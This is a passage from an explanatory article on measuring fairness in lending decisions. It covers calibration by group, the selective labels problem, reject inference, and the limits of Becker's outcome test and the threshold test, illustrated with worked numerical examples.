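Reich and Vijaykumar prove a result that helps explain why such errors are hard to see in a decision. If accepted members of each group repay at a rate of at least t, and rejected members would have repaid at a rate below t, then some score calibrated by group produces exactly the same decision at cutoff t. For the borrowers in Groups X and Y, that score is 0.90 for everyone. The repayment rates therefore show that a calibrated score could have produced the decision, but not that the lender's own score was calibrated.

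The rates can still expose some bad scores. If a lender applies a cutoff of 0.80 and a large group of its borrowers repays at only 70%, the score must be too high for at least some of them. But to find errors like those in Group Y, a lender has to compare repayment at each score.

### What ordinary training guarantees

Lenders commonly build scores by training a model to predict repayment as accurately as possible, without any requirement about fairness. In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt show that such a score will be close to calibrated by group if its predictions are close enough to the best possible ones. They measure the remaining error with two gaps:

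sufficiency gap = E[ |E[Y ∣ S] − E[Y ∣ S, A]| ]

calibration gap = E[ |S − E[Y ∣ S, A]| ]

The sufficiency gap compares the repayment rate of everyone with a given score to the rate in the applicant's own group at that score, and averages the difference over all applicants. The calibration gap uses the score itself in place of the overall rate. Among the borrowers in Groups X and Y, both gaps are 2.5 percentage points. At a score of 0.95, for example, 92.5% of all borrowers repay, 2.5 points from each group's rate. The score itself is right for Group X and 5 points off for Group Y.

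The theorem states that neither gap can be larger than

4 × √((L − L*) / κ)

Here L is the score's average loss, meaning the penalty for its prediction errors, and L* is the average loss of the best predictor that uses both the applicant's features and group. The difference, L − L*, is the excess risk. κ depends on the choice of loss and equals 1 for squared error. The proof requires the loss to meet some conditions, including that it grows at least as fast as a multiple of the squared error. Squared error and the logistic loss, which logistic regression minimises, both meet them. The theorem holds however the lender produced the score.

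In the example of Groups X and Y, the score is off by 0.05 for half of the borrowers, so the excess risk under squared error is 0.05² / 2 = 0.00125. The theorem guarantees that the gaps are at most about 14 points, far more than the actual 2.5. It is useful mainly because it shows that the gaps must disappear as the excess risk approaches zero. The bound is proportional to the square root of the excess risk, so halving the bound requires cutting the excess risk by three quarters. The paper also gives examples where the gaps shrink this slowly, so no equally general theorem could remove the square root. For a single group, the bound is weaker when the group is a smaller share of the population.

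Excess risk can come from too little data, a model too simple to capture the patterns in it, or missing information about the group. In the earlier example of the lenient bank clerks, if nothing in the lender's data indicates an applicant's sex, training on more loans won't close the gap between men and women. The risk in the theorem covers everyone the lender scores, but the lender only observes repayment on the loans it made.

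The paper tested its predictions on census data about the incomes of 48,842 people and records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County. Ordinary logistic regression produced scores that were fairly close to calibrated by group, even when group membership wasn't one of the model's inputs. Neither data set concerns loans, but the findings suggest that the result holds outside idealised conditions.

A small gap in repayment rates isn't evidence of a good score either. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives the example of a score equal to one minus the true probability of repayment. In the invented population, this score would be 0.05 for the safest applicants and 0.60 for the riskiest. It satisfies sufficiency perfectly, but a lender that accepted the applicants with the highest scores would choose the riskiest borrowers.

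An accurate score also violates separation when base rates differ and repayment remains uncertain. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove a minimum size for this violation too. In the invented population, the score is as accurate as possible, but people who would repay average 0.88 in Group 1 and 0.80 in Group 2.

The sufficiency guarantee applies to the score, not to the decision. In the invented population, the score's excess risk is zero, so its sufficiency gap is also zero. The same formula with D in place of S gives a gap of about 1.5 points, the average effect of the unequal rates among accepted and rejected applicants. The theorem can be applied to the decision if we treat it as a score with two values, but that score has its own excess risk because it doesn't distinguish an applicant at 0.95 from one at 0.85. Better training can't remove that excess risk as long as the lender gives both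 applicants the same answer.

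## What a lender can verify from its own records

In the invented population, the groups' repayment rates differ by 2.5 percentage points among accepted applicants and by 5 points among rejected ones. A real lender could calculate only the first gap, because it sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it accepts. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, since outcomes are called "labels" in machine learning. As D'Amour explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), a decision system generates the data used to judge it. One response is to treat accepted applicants as if they were the whole population, and *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that most methods for making predictions fair offer no better solution.

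### What each comparison needs

The table lists the comparisons from the earlier sections. The third column is for a lender that has kept every application, and the fourth is for someone who has only the loan records.

| Comparison between groups | Whose outcomes it needs | With all applications | With funded loans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate (independence) | Nobody's | Possible | Impossible |
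| Repayment rate among the accepted (predictive parity) | Accepted applicants' | Possible | Possible |
| Would-repay rate among the rejected (the other half of sufficiency) | Rejected applicants' | Impossible | Impossible |
| True positive rate (equal opportunity) | Everyone's | Impossible | Impossible |
| False positive rate (the other half of separation) | Everyone's | Impossible | Impossible |
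| Base rate | Everyone's | Impossible | Impossible |
| Calibration by group | Everyone's | Only at accepted scores | Only at accepted scores, if the records include them |

*On Consequentialism and Fairness* (Card and Smith, 2020) likewise distinguishes acceptance rates, which can be compared using decisions alone, from equal opportunity and calibration, which also require outcomes for rejected people. *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) counts it as an advantage of comparing repayment among approved applicants that this doesn't require those outcomes. *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues, 2025) calls it "generally infeasible" to calculate the error rates for mortgages, and works around the problem by using people who applied to several lenders.

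Published true positive rates for lending therefore usually depend on estimates. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*, for example, compares these rates between richer and poorer neighbourhoods, but the researchers explain in a footnote that they had to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

Predictive parity is the only standard outcome-based comparison of decisions that a lender can check without further assumptions. Sufficiency also requires equal repayment rates among rejected applicants, which the lender cannot observe. With the cutoff at 0.95, for instance, the lender's records would be the same whether the two groups' rejected applicants would have repaid at 70% and 65%, as they would here, or at 20% and 90%.

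Even for approved applicants, a lender's repayment records are slightly incomplete, because some turn the loan down and the lender never sees whether they would have repaid. The lender can either count only funded loans as acceptances or assume that people who declined an offer would have repaid as often as those who took it.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that if a lender gets around the missing outcomes by calculating every rate from its borrowers alone, the results guarantee nothing about applicants as a whole. Equal opportunity is the clearest example. Among borrowers who repaid, the acceptance rate is 100% in every group because the lender accepted all its borrowers, so the gap between groups is always zero, however the lender treated the people it refused.

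Loan records are also more useful for evaluating stricter rules than looser ones. The lender in the example already lends to everyone with a score of 0.95, so it can look up how they repaid before deciding whether to raise its cutoff from 0.80 to 0.95. It has no repayment data for the people it would add by lowering the cutoff to 0.60. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) uses the example of a bank with an online platform for small loans to warn that fairness results for previously approved borrowers may not carry over to everyone who applies.

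### How far the missing outcomes could move the rates

The lender can still bound each group's true positive rate without knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The rate is lowest if all of them would have repaid, and it is 100% if all of them would have defaulted. In Group 1, 740 accepted applicants repay and the lender rejects 200 people, so the rate is at least 740 / (740 + 200), or 78.7%. In Group 2, 540 repay and the lender rejects 400, so the rate is at least 540 / (540 + 400), or 57.4%.

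| Rate | Group 1, possible range | Group 1, actual | Group 2, possible range | Group 2, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would-repay rate among the rejected | 0–100% | 55% | 0–100% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 78.7–100% | 87.1% | 57.4–100% | 73.0% |
| False positive rate | 23.1–100% | 40.0% | 13.0–100% | 23.1% |
| Base rate | 74–94% | 85% | 54–94% | 74% |

These ranges are too wide to show which group fares better. Group 1's true positive rate could be 42.6 percentage points higher than Group 2's or 21.3 points lower. The ranges are wider for Group 2 because the lender rejects more of its members and so knows less about them.

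If we make the mild assumption that rejected applicants would have repaid no more often than accepted ones, a group's true positive rate is at least its acceptance rate. The two are equal when the lender's choices are unrelated to repayment. This assumption raises the lower limits to 80% and 60%, but the upper limits stay at 100%.

Collecting more loans of the same kind doesn't narrow the ranges, because each new batch of applications leaves the same share of outcomes missing. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) separates this uncertainty from sampling error and limits it with a number, Γ. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, the odds of repayment may differ by at most a factor of Γ between those with known outcomes and those with missing ones. If half of the accepted applicants with certain characteristics repay and Γ is 2, between a third and two thirds of the rejected applicants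 with those characteristics would have repaid. If Γ is 1, the two groups must repay at the same rate.

Γ can't be estimated from the data, so someone has to choose it on other grounds. In the invented population, accepted members of Group 1 have odds of repaying of about 12.3 to 1, and rejected members about 1.2 to 1. A lender that compared all accepted members with all rejected members would need a Γ of just over 10 for its range to include the true value. Comparing people with more similar characteristics would allow a smaller Γ, but the method works only if every kind of applicant has some chance of being accepted. A lender that applies a strict cutoff has accepted nobody with a score of 0.60, so it has no borrowers to compare with the applicants it rejected at that score.

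### Investors, servicers and auditors

Many people who want to check a lender's decisions don't have its applications. An investor buys loans, a servicer collects payments, and an outside auditor may receive only a file of funded loans. None of them can calculate an acceptance rate, because they don't know how many people applied.

An investor who bought all the loans in the example would see 1,400 borrowers, 800 of them from Group 1. Those 800 could have come from 1,000 applicants or from 8,000. Without outside information on who applied, the investor can use the table only to compare the groups' repayment rates, 92.5% against 90%. This makes predictive parity important in practice even for people who would prefer another criterion.

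In the United States, information on mortgage borrowers' race and repayment can be in separate data sets. According to Elzayn and colleagues, the records that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act include the applicant's race and the lender's decision, but not whether the borrower repaid. McDash, a commercial data set, tracks monthly payments, but it doesn't include race and covers only funded loans. Elzayn and colleagues matched the two using details such as the date, the amount and the property's ZIP code. They kept only unique matches, which left between 47% and 67% of the McDash loans, depending on the year. Using the matched loans to compare repayment across racial groups assumes that the gaps were similar among the unmatched loans.

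### When the records don't include the group

Outside mortgages, American lenders generally may not collect an applicant's race or sex, so auditors often infer them. The usual method for race, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. Coots, Nyarko and colleagues (2025), in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, used BISG probabilities for race and first names for sex in an audit of a financial technology company. They counted each borrower partly towards each group, in proportion to the probabilities. As a check, they instead assigned each borrower to the most likely group and got broadly similar results.

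Wrong labels mix the groups, which usually makes a gap look smaller. Suppose a method labels 85% of the borrowers in each group of the invented population correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to repayment. The borrowers it assigns to Group 1 are then 680 people from Group 1 and 90 from Group 2, and together they repay at 92.2%. Those it assigns to Group 2 repay at 90.5%. The measured gap is therefore 1.7 percentage points, while the true gap is 2.5.

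If the mistakes are related to repayment, the gap can grow instead. This is plausible when group is inferred from addresses, because people who live mostly among another group may differ financially from the rest of their own. Suppose the 90 mislabelled members of Group 2 all have a score of 0.95, and the 120 mislabelled members of Group 1 all have a score of 0.85. The apparent repayment rates become 94.0% and 88.3%, and the gap more than doubles to 5.6 points, although the method is just as accurate as before.

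Weighting borrowers by their estimated probability of belonging to each group gives reliable repayment rates only if members of different groups with the same surname and neighbourhood repay at the same rate. Otherwise, even with correct probabilities, the calculation attributes part of one group's repayment record to the other. An auditor can estimate the error by collecting self-reported group membership from some borrowers and comparing it with the inferred labels, separately for those who repaid and those who defaulted.

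### What a sound comparison of repayment needs

The lender has to watch every loan for the same length of time. Suppose borrowers who default do so at an even pace over two years, and the lender has observed Group 1's loans for two years but Group 2's for only one. Half of Group 2's 60 defaults haven't happened yet, so its repayment rate appears to be 95%, higher than Group 1's 92.5%. Elzayn and colleagues avoid this by counting a mortgage as a default if the borrower falls at least 90 days behind within 24 months, and leaving out loans too recent to have 24 months of records.

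The loans being compared should also have similar terms, since terms affect repayment. Coots and colleagues looked only at three-year loans from 2019. But if a lender gives one group worse terms, comparing only loans with similar terms leaves out any harm those worse terms do. Reporting the repayment gap both with and without this restriction is safer.

Early repayment can distort the comparison too. A borrower who pays off a loan after three months has repaid it, but some data sets exclude such loans because the later months are missing. Suppose 200 of Group 1's borrowers repay early and nobody in Group 2 does. If an analyst drops those loans, Group 1's repayment rate is 540 out of 600, or 90%, and the gap disappears.

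Early repayment needs different treatment when the measure is profit, because the lender loses interest it expected to earn. Coots and colleagues calculated annual returns, which are undefined for a loan the borrower pays off in the month it starts, so they recorded the first payment as one month after the loan began. They counted loans with no payments at all as a return of −100%.

Even a careful comparison may involve too few loans. The standard error of a gap between two repayment rates, p₁ and p₂, from n₁ and n₂ loans is

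√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

With 800 loans at a 92.5% repayment rate in one group and 600 at 90% in the other, the standard error of the gap is about 1.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.5-point gap runs from about −0.5 to 5.5 points, so the lender couldn't rule out equal repayment or a gap twice as large as the real one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5-point gap at the 5% significance level, it would need about three times as many loans from each group.

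The formula also assumes that borrowers default independently. If many of them work for the same employer or live in the same town, one closure can cause many defaults at once, so the uncertainty is greater than the formula gives.

### Accepting some applicants at random

A lender can learn most directly how rejected applicants would have repaid by lending to some of them. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo accepted in the normal way.

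The identity from the first section can be used with these figures to estimate the default rate among rejected applicants. Monedo historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the default rate was also 39% among those in the random sample whom it would normally have accepted, then it was between about 73% and 84% among those it would have rejected. A lender that records each applicant's group could make the same calculation for each group and complete the test of sufficiency.

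Random acceptance needs few assumptions, but the lottery has to cover everyone the lender would otherwise reject. If the lender in the example includes only applicants who narrowly missed the cutoff, those with a score of 0.60, it will find that 60% repay in both groups. The would-repay rates will then look equal, although they are actually 55% and 50%. The lender also has to offer these borrowers the same loan terms it wants to use in the comparison.

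Cost is the main obstacle. Measuring the 5-point gap among rejected applicants with a standard error of 2.5 points requires lending to about 800 of them, chosen at random, in each group. If a default costs four times the profit on a repaid loan, each of these loans loses on average 1.25 times that profit in Group 1 and 1.5 times in Group 2. The test costs as much as the lender earns on 2,200 repaid loans, which is its normal profit from about 5,500 applicants. The loans can also harm the borrowers, about half of whom will default.

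Smaller trials can answer easier questions. *The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026) simulates lenders that deliberately approve a fraction of rejected applicants. On three real data sets, approving 2% to 5% of them was enough to show, at almost no cost, how badly a lender's past decisions were distorting its new models. Comparing groups can require a larger fraction. In the invented population, 5% of the rejected applicants is only 10 people from Group 1 and 20 from Group 2, which gives the gap a standard error of about 19 points.

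A digital lender in Kenya, studied in *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* (2024), randomly approves some applications it would otherwise reject. One round of random approvals may not be enough, because applicants change. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) notes that average American credit scores have been rising, so a rule based on old data can become outdated. It recommends repeatedly accepting some applicants the model would reject, despite the cost.

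A lender may be able to learn more from each extra outcome by carefully choosing which outcomes to collect. Mansouri hid known repayment outcomes and then recovered some of them to measure how much this reduced uncertainty about a model's largest prediction errors. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes at random removed 16% of the uncertainty, while recovering the most informative 16% removed a median of 61%. For a would-repay rate, every rejected applicant counts equally, so the most informative outcomes are the ones the lender can predict least well.

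### Rejected applicants' loans from other lenders

An applicant rejected by one lender may borrow from another, and credit bureaus collect repayment records from many lenders. A lender could therefore look up how its rejected applicants repaid their other loans. This costs far less than lending to them, but it assumes that the rejected applicants who found credit elsewhere are similar to those who didn't, and that they repaid the other loan as they would have repaid this one.

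The first assumption is doubtful, because other lenders also try to choose people who will repay. Suppose they accept half of the rejected applicants with a score of 0.60 but only a tenth of those with a score of 0.40. The bureau's records would then cover 80 people from Group 1, who repay at 58.8%, and 120 from Group 2, who repay at 56.7%. Both figures are too high, and the gap between them is about 2 points instead of 5.

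The second assumption fails if the other loan is smaller, shorter or more expensive. A person who keeps up with a small store-card balance might not manage a car loan, and someone who defaults on a very expensive short-term loan might have repaid a cheaper one.

Using a bureau's credit score is different because the score is itself a prediction. Kozodoi and colleagues used bureau scores to label rejected applicants as likely to repay or default, then trained a new model on the larger data set. In Monedo's random sample, 25.1% of the people this model would accept defaulted, compared with 23.9% for a model that ignored rejected applicants.

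### Statistical reject inference

Lenders use the term "reject inference" for estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid. In its simplest form, the lender trains a model on accepted borrowers and applies it to rejected applicants. This assumes that accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded characteristics would repay at the same rate. The assumption is reasonable if the lender decided using only those characteristics. It can fail if staff overrule the score for reasons they don't record, such as a court judgment against the applicant.

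A lender that follows its score automatically has no unrecorded reasons for its decisions, but it also has no borrowers below the cutoff, so its model has to extrapolate there. If staff often overrule the score, the lender does have some borrowers below the cutoff, but they may differ from the applicants with the same scores whom the staff rejected.

In the invented population, extrapolating from the score would give the correct would-repay rates, 55% and 50%, because the score is the true probability of repayment. A real lender that did this would be assuming that its score is accurate for rejected members of both groups, which is a large part of what a fairness check is meant to test.

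Errors in these estimates can also create or hide gaps between groups. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the error in a group's estimated base rate equals its rejection rate multiplied by the model's average error for rejected applicants. Suppose the model overestimates repayment by 10 points for rejected applicants in both groups. The estimated base rate is then 2 points too high in Group 1, where the lender rejects 20% of applicants, and 4 points too high in Group 2, where it rejects 40%. The estimated gap in base rates is therefore 9 points instead of 11, even though the model's average error for rejected applicants is the same in both groups.

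Kozodoi and colleagues compared nine ways of correcting for the missing outcomes, using Monedo's random sample to test the results on all kinds of applicants. Only four did better overall than ignoring rejected applicants. The best was their own method, which labels only some of the rejected applicants, leaving out those who differ most from accepted borrowers. It lowered the default rate among the people the model would accept from 23.9% to 22.1%. They conclude that reject inference has modest potential for improving a lender's model. They had more success evaluating models. Using old scores to fill in the missing outcomes reduced the typical error in the AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, from 0.12 to 0.01.

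The usual tests can also favour the wrong method. Scarone and Baeza-Yates found that a lender that never lent to rejected applicants scored better on overall accuracy, while one that did lend to them scored better on the quality of its rejections. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, which proposes another way to label rejected applicants, reports a similar trade-off between standard accuracy and performance on those applicants.

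More elaborate methods are meant to account for unrecorded reasons. One uses a "shadow variable", a characteristic that helps predict repayment but has no separate effect on the lender's decision. In principle, such a variable lets a statistician work out how the decision depended on repayment itself. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) re-examines a study, co-authored by Bücker, that applied this method to a German bank. The bank had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The original study used the number of months an applicant had lived at their current address as its shadow variable. That number had almost no effect on acceptance, as the method requires, but it was also almost unrelated to repayment.

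The estimates were correspondingly imprecise. In the original result, an applicant who would repay had 939 times the odds of acceptance of an otherwise similar applicant who would default. Bücker's new 95% range for that ratio is 1.6 to about 630,000.

None of the bank's 13 recorded characteristics would have worked much better. Bücker also checked 1.8 million applications to the online lender Lending Club from 2014 and found no usable shadow variable among six characteristics. He proves that this is to be expected, because a lender that builds its score to predict default will use any characteristic that helps, and the characteristic then affects who gets a loan. A usable shadow variable would have to predict repayment in a way the lender's score had missed.

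Without one, a statistician can still assume a limit on how much unrecorded information affected the decisions. For the German bank's existing customers, Bücker assumed that someone who would repay was at most 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as someone with the same recorded characteristics who would default. Nine of the scorecard's coefficients were statistically significant among accepted borrowers. When Bücker extended the analysis to rejected applicants under this assumption, only one of the nine, for the lowest credit-bureau class, was still clearly positive or negative.

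## What unequal repayment proves about discrimination

The lender in the invented population applies one cutoff to everybody, yet its Group 1 borrowers repay more often than its Group 2 borrowers. Researchers have often treated gaps like this as evidence of discrimination, following an argument by the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1993), in *Nobel Lecture*, objected to studies of mortgage lending that compared approval rates for black and white applicants with similar incomes and credit histories. He wanted to compare how profitable the loans were instead, because a bank that discriminates against minority applicants should earn more on the loans it makes to them than on its loans to white borrowers.

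### Becker's outcome test

Becker's version compares profits, but many researchers apply the test to repayment alone. In that form, the argument has four steps:

1. The lender estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and accepts everyone who meets some bar.
2. A lender that discriminates against a group sets a higher bar for it.
3. Raising a group's bar raises the repayment rate among its accepted members, because the lender now rejects the riskiest people it used to accept.
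4. So if one group's borrowers repay more often than another's, the lender must have set a higher bar for them.

The outcome test is popular partly because it needs only the loan records and each borrower's group. A study of approval rates has to adjust for everything the lender legitimately considered, and Coots and colleagues note that lenders' models often use thousands of proprietary variables.

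However, the fourth step doesn't follow from the first three. The third step compares a group with itself under two different bars, while the fourth compares two groups. The fourth step is valid only if the groups would repay at the same rate under the same bar, and infra-marginality means they may not. Becker's reasoning was about marginal borrowers, the people who only just qualify. A discriminating bank accepts some marginally profitable white applicants whom it would turn down if they were black.

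The repayment rate gives an upper limit on the bar. If 90% of a group's borrowers repay and the lender's estimates are accurate, the bar for that group can't be above 0.90, but it could be anywhere below that.

### A false alarm and a false pass

With the same cutoff of 0.80 for everyone, 92.5% of accepted borrowers repay in Group 1 and 90% in Group 2. The outcome test wrongly indicates that the lender held Group 1 to a stricter standard than Group 2, when both groups faced the same cutoff.

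The outcome test can also miss discrimination. Suppose the lender treats Group 1 as before, but in Group 2 accepts all 300 applicants with a repayment probability of 0.95 and only 100 of the 300 with a probability of 0.85. Of these 400 borrowers, 285 + 85 = 370 repay, which is 92.5%, the same rate as in Group 1. The lender passes the outcome test and satisfies predictive parity, but it has turned away 200 people from Group 2 who were as likely to repay as 200 people it accepted from Group 1.

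This 400-approval rule doesn't satisfy sufficiency. Of the 600 people it rejects from Group 2, 370 (61.7%) would have repaid, compared with 55% of those it rejects from Group 1. The lender can't see this difference in its records.

If the lender discriminated less severely and accepted 200 of the 300 Group 2 applicants at 0.85, Group 2's repayment rate would be 91%, and the test would suggest that the lender favoured Group 2. The test indicates discrimination against Group 2 only if the lender accepts fewer than 100 of these 300 applicants.

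Comparing profits doesn't help if everyone pays the same interest. Suppose a repaid loan earns $1 and a default costs $4. Under the common cutoff, the lender earns an average of 62.5 cents per loan in Group 1 and 50 cents in Group 2. Under the 400-approval rule, it earns 62.5 cents in both. Becker's theory measures discrimination by the profit a firm gives up to avoid a group. Here that is $50, or 25 cents for each of the 200 people turned away. That profit would have come from loans the lender didn't make, so it doesn't appear in a comparison of existing loans.

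### Lenders that care about more than repayment

Interest rates often rise with risk, which can make comparing profits much more informative. Coots and colleagues argue that in a competitive market, a lender that is indifferent to risk will price every loan to earn the same expected return. Suppose the lender wants a 5% return and recovers nothing from a defaulter. It charges 10.5% interest at a score of 0.95 and 23.5% at 0.85. Each group's loans then have an expected return of 5%, whatever its mix of scores. If one group's loans earned more, its members would have paid too much for their level of risk.

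Infra-marginality is a problem again if the lender dislikes risk. Suppose it wants a 5% return from borrowers with a 0.95 chance of repaying and 7% from those with a 0.85 chance, regardless of group. The average return is then 5.5% in Group 1 and 6% in Group 2, which looks like discrimination against Group 2. The company that Coots and colleagues studied does set higher targets for riskier loans, so the researchers checked whether its less profitable groups were safer, and found that they weren't. They also considered whether some groups shop around more and accept only the cheapest offers, which would lower the lender's profit without any favouritism.

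The people who approve loans may also have different goals from their employer. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2018) studied a British high-cost lender that judged its loan examiners by defaults on customers' first loans. The lender's long-run profits depended mainly on how many loans each customer took out. An examiner who tries only to avoid defaults may therefore reject applicants who would have been unusually profitable. If these applicants are more common in one group, comparing profits will indicate bias that comparing defaults won't. The researchers found this pattern for immigrants and older people.

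Social lenders may accept lower returns to help a disadvantaged group. For these lenders, Cozarenco and Szafarz (2024), in *How to identify lending bias when the lender's goal is not profit?*, recommend comparing groups on both the share of loaned money they repay and the share of their applications the lender approves.

### Lenders that predict badly

The first step of Becker's argument also assumes that the lender predicts repayment correctly. Suppose the lender's scores are 10 percentage points too low for everyone in Group 2. An applicant whose true chance of repaying is 0.85 gets a score of 0.75 and falls below the cutoff. The lender accepts only the 300 Group 2 applicants whose true chance is 0.95, so Group 2's borrowers repay at 95%, compared with 92.5% in Group 1.

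The outcome test now correctly indicates that Group 2 faced a higher bar. The lender meant to use a threshold of 0.80 for everybody, but members of Group 2 needed a true probability of at least 0.90. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Johann Gaebler and Sharad Goel count this as discrimination because they define the bar by true risk. They also note that such tests can't separate intentional from unintentional double standards. Dobbie and colleagues likewise show that prejudice, inaccurate stereotypes and badly designed staff incentives can all produce the same difference in profits.

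### Lenders that use group membership to predict

A lender may also treat groups differently because group membership improves its predictions. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Suppose a lender knows only an applicant's group, V or W, and whether their credit report is strong or fair. Each group has 100 applicants with each kind of report.

| Credit report | Repayment in Group V | Repayment in Group W |
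|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90%, accepted | 86%, accepted |
| Fair | 82%, accepted | 75%, rejected |
| All accepted | 172 of 200, or 86% | 86 of 100, or 86% |

The lender requires an expected repayment rate of 80% from every applicant, so it passes Becker's outcome test. Yet an applicant with a fair report gets a loan in Group V and is refused one in Group W. The test can't detect this, because the lender has applied the same threshold to its best estimate for each person. Dobbie and colleagues accept this limit because they want to measure bias, not statistical discrimination, though they note that British and American law forbids both.

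Longhofer and Peters (2003), in *Self-Selection and Discrimination in Credit Markets*, instead define discrimination as a bank requiring a stronger application from one group, whatever the reason. By this definition, the lender above discriminates against Group W. Yet among borrowers with strong reports, Group W repays less often, which would indicate leniency towards that group under an outcome test.

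### Applicants who stay away

Loan records also depend on who applies. Suppose 200 people in Group 2 at 0.85 don't apply because they expect a refusal, and the lender accepts every applicant at 0.80 or above. It makes 400 loans to Group 2, of which 370 are repaid. An investor would see the same loans as under the 400-approval rule, although this lender didn't reject anyone above the cutoff.

Longhofer and Peters model how prejudice at one bank can affect another through applicants' choices of where to apply. Some banks are prejudiced against minority applicants, and it takes time and effort to find out which. Minority applicants with strong finances expect approval almost anywhere, so they don't search. Those with weaker finances try to find an unprejudiced bank, which then gets riskier minority applicants on average. No bank can judge risk perfectly, so the unprejudiced bank may come to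 demand stronger applications from minority applicants too.

The unprejudiced bank's minority borrowers then default more often than white borrowers with equally strong applications, while the prejudiced bank's minority borrowers default less often. Someone comparing default rates would detect the prejudiced bank's discrimination but wrongly infer that the unprejudiced bank favours minority applicants, even though both banks hold them to a stricter standard. If prejudice drives enough of the weaker minority applicants out of the market, the unprejudiced bank may instead demand stronger applications from white applicants than from minority applicants.

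### Comparing borrowers at the margin

The most direct fix is to compare only marginal borrowers, as Becker's reasoning requires. Lenders don't usually record which borrowers were marginal, so researchers look for similar applicants who faced stricter and more lenient decision-makers. The lender that Dobbie and colleagues studied assigned new applicants to loan examiners in rotation, so examiners in the same branch who handled the same nationality saw similar applicants.

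Suppose two examiners each see 1,000 people from each group in the invented population. The strict examiner accepts only applicants at 0.95, and the lenient one also accepts those at 0.85.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict examiner | 600 accepted, 570 repay | 300 accepted, 285 repay |
| Lenient examiner | 800 accepted, 740 repay | 600 accepted, 540 repay |
| Additional borrowers | 200, of whom 170 repay | 300, of whom 255 repay |
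| Repayment among them | 85% | 85% |

The marginal borrowers repay at the same rate, so this comparison avoids the false alarm. It assumes that the lenient examiner accepts everyone the strict one would, and it needs enough loans to measure a difference between differences. It can't be used for a lender that makes all its decisions with one automated rule, unless the rule changes or the lender experiments with it.

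The marginal comparison still fails to detect the 400-approval rule. If the lenient examiner accepted only 100 of Group 2's applicants at 0.85, their repayment rate would still be 85%. Coots and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own test, which can't detect a lender that refuses some minority applicants at random and treats the rest fairly.

Longhofer and Peters cite Ferguson and Peters's finding that when credit is rationed, a prejudiced lender can discriminate without giving up profit or creating a difference in default between marginal borrowers. Suppose the lender in the example has money for only 1,200 loans. After accepting all 900 people at 0.95, it has 300 loans left for the 500 people at 0.85. A fair lottery would give 120 of these loans to Group 1 and 180 to Group 2, and the groups would repay at 93.3% and 91.3%. If the lender instead gave 200 to Group 1 and 100 to Group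 2, both groups would repay at 92.5%, and the lender would make the same profit.

The marginal test can also wrongly indicate discrimination if applicants respond to the lender's policy. When behaviour is fixed, the lender's gains and losses determine the best bar, which is the same for every group. In *Outcome Tests for Policies*, Lee, Pai and Vohra (2021) consider a decision-maker who announces a rule in advance, knowing that people will adapt to it. For example, a higher bar might encourage people to improve their finances, and one group might respond more than the other. A lender with no preference between groups would then generally choose different bars. Testing such a lender requires an estimate of how each group's behaviour changes with the bar, which is harder to get than the repayment rate among marginal borrowers.

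### The threshold test

Camelia Simoiu, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel developed the threshold test, which estimates the bars themselves. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* explains the difficulty with two hypothetical groups of drivers, red and blue. Police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. These rates would result if police searched red drivers with at least a 30% chance of carrying contraband and blue drivers with at least a 35% chance, which is harsher on red drivers because officers search them on weaker suspicion. The same rates could also result from bars of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue, which is harsher on blue drivers. The two cases differ in how risk varies within each group, which the four rates don't reveal.

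For each group in each police department, the test estimates three unknowns: the average risk, how much risk varies, and the bar for a search. The data contain only two rates, for searches and for successful searches. The researchers therefore assume that risk follows a particular family of curves, called beta distributions, and that the average and the variation each combine one effect for the group and one for the department. With at least three groups and five departments, there are then fewer unknowns than observed rates.

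Researchers applied the threshold test to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. In Raleigh, searches found contraband on 16% of the black drivers searched and 13% of the white drivers. Under the outcome test, this would indicate discrimination against white drivers. But the threshold test indicated discrimination against black drivers, because it estimated that officers searched them when the chance of finding contraband was at least 6%, compared with 9% for white drivers. The researchers suggest that black drivers who were stopped may have been more likely to have contraband in plain view. When officers searched because they saw suspected contraband, they found it 52% of the time, much more often than in other searches.

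A lender with many branches could run the test with branches in place of police departments, but Cozarenco and Szafarz noted in 2024 that nobody had yet adapted it to credit. The invented lender couldn't use the test because it has only two groups and one set of decisions. Gaebler and Goel also criticise the test because its results depend on the assumed curves. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) adds that the test takes considerable statistical knowledge to carry out. Even if the test measures a difference between bars correctly, that difference may have a legitimate cause, such as searches that require fewer resources in some neighbourhoods.

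### Combining acceptance and repayment rates

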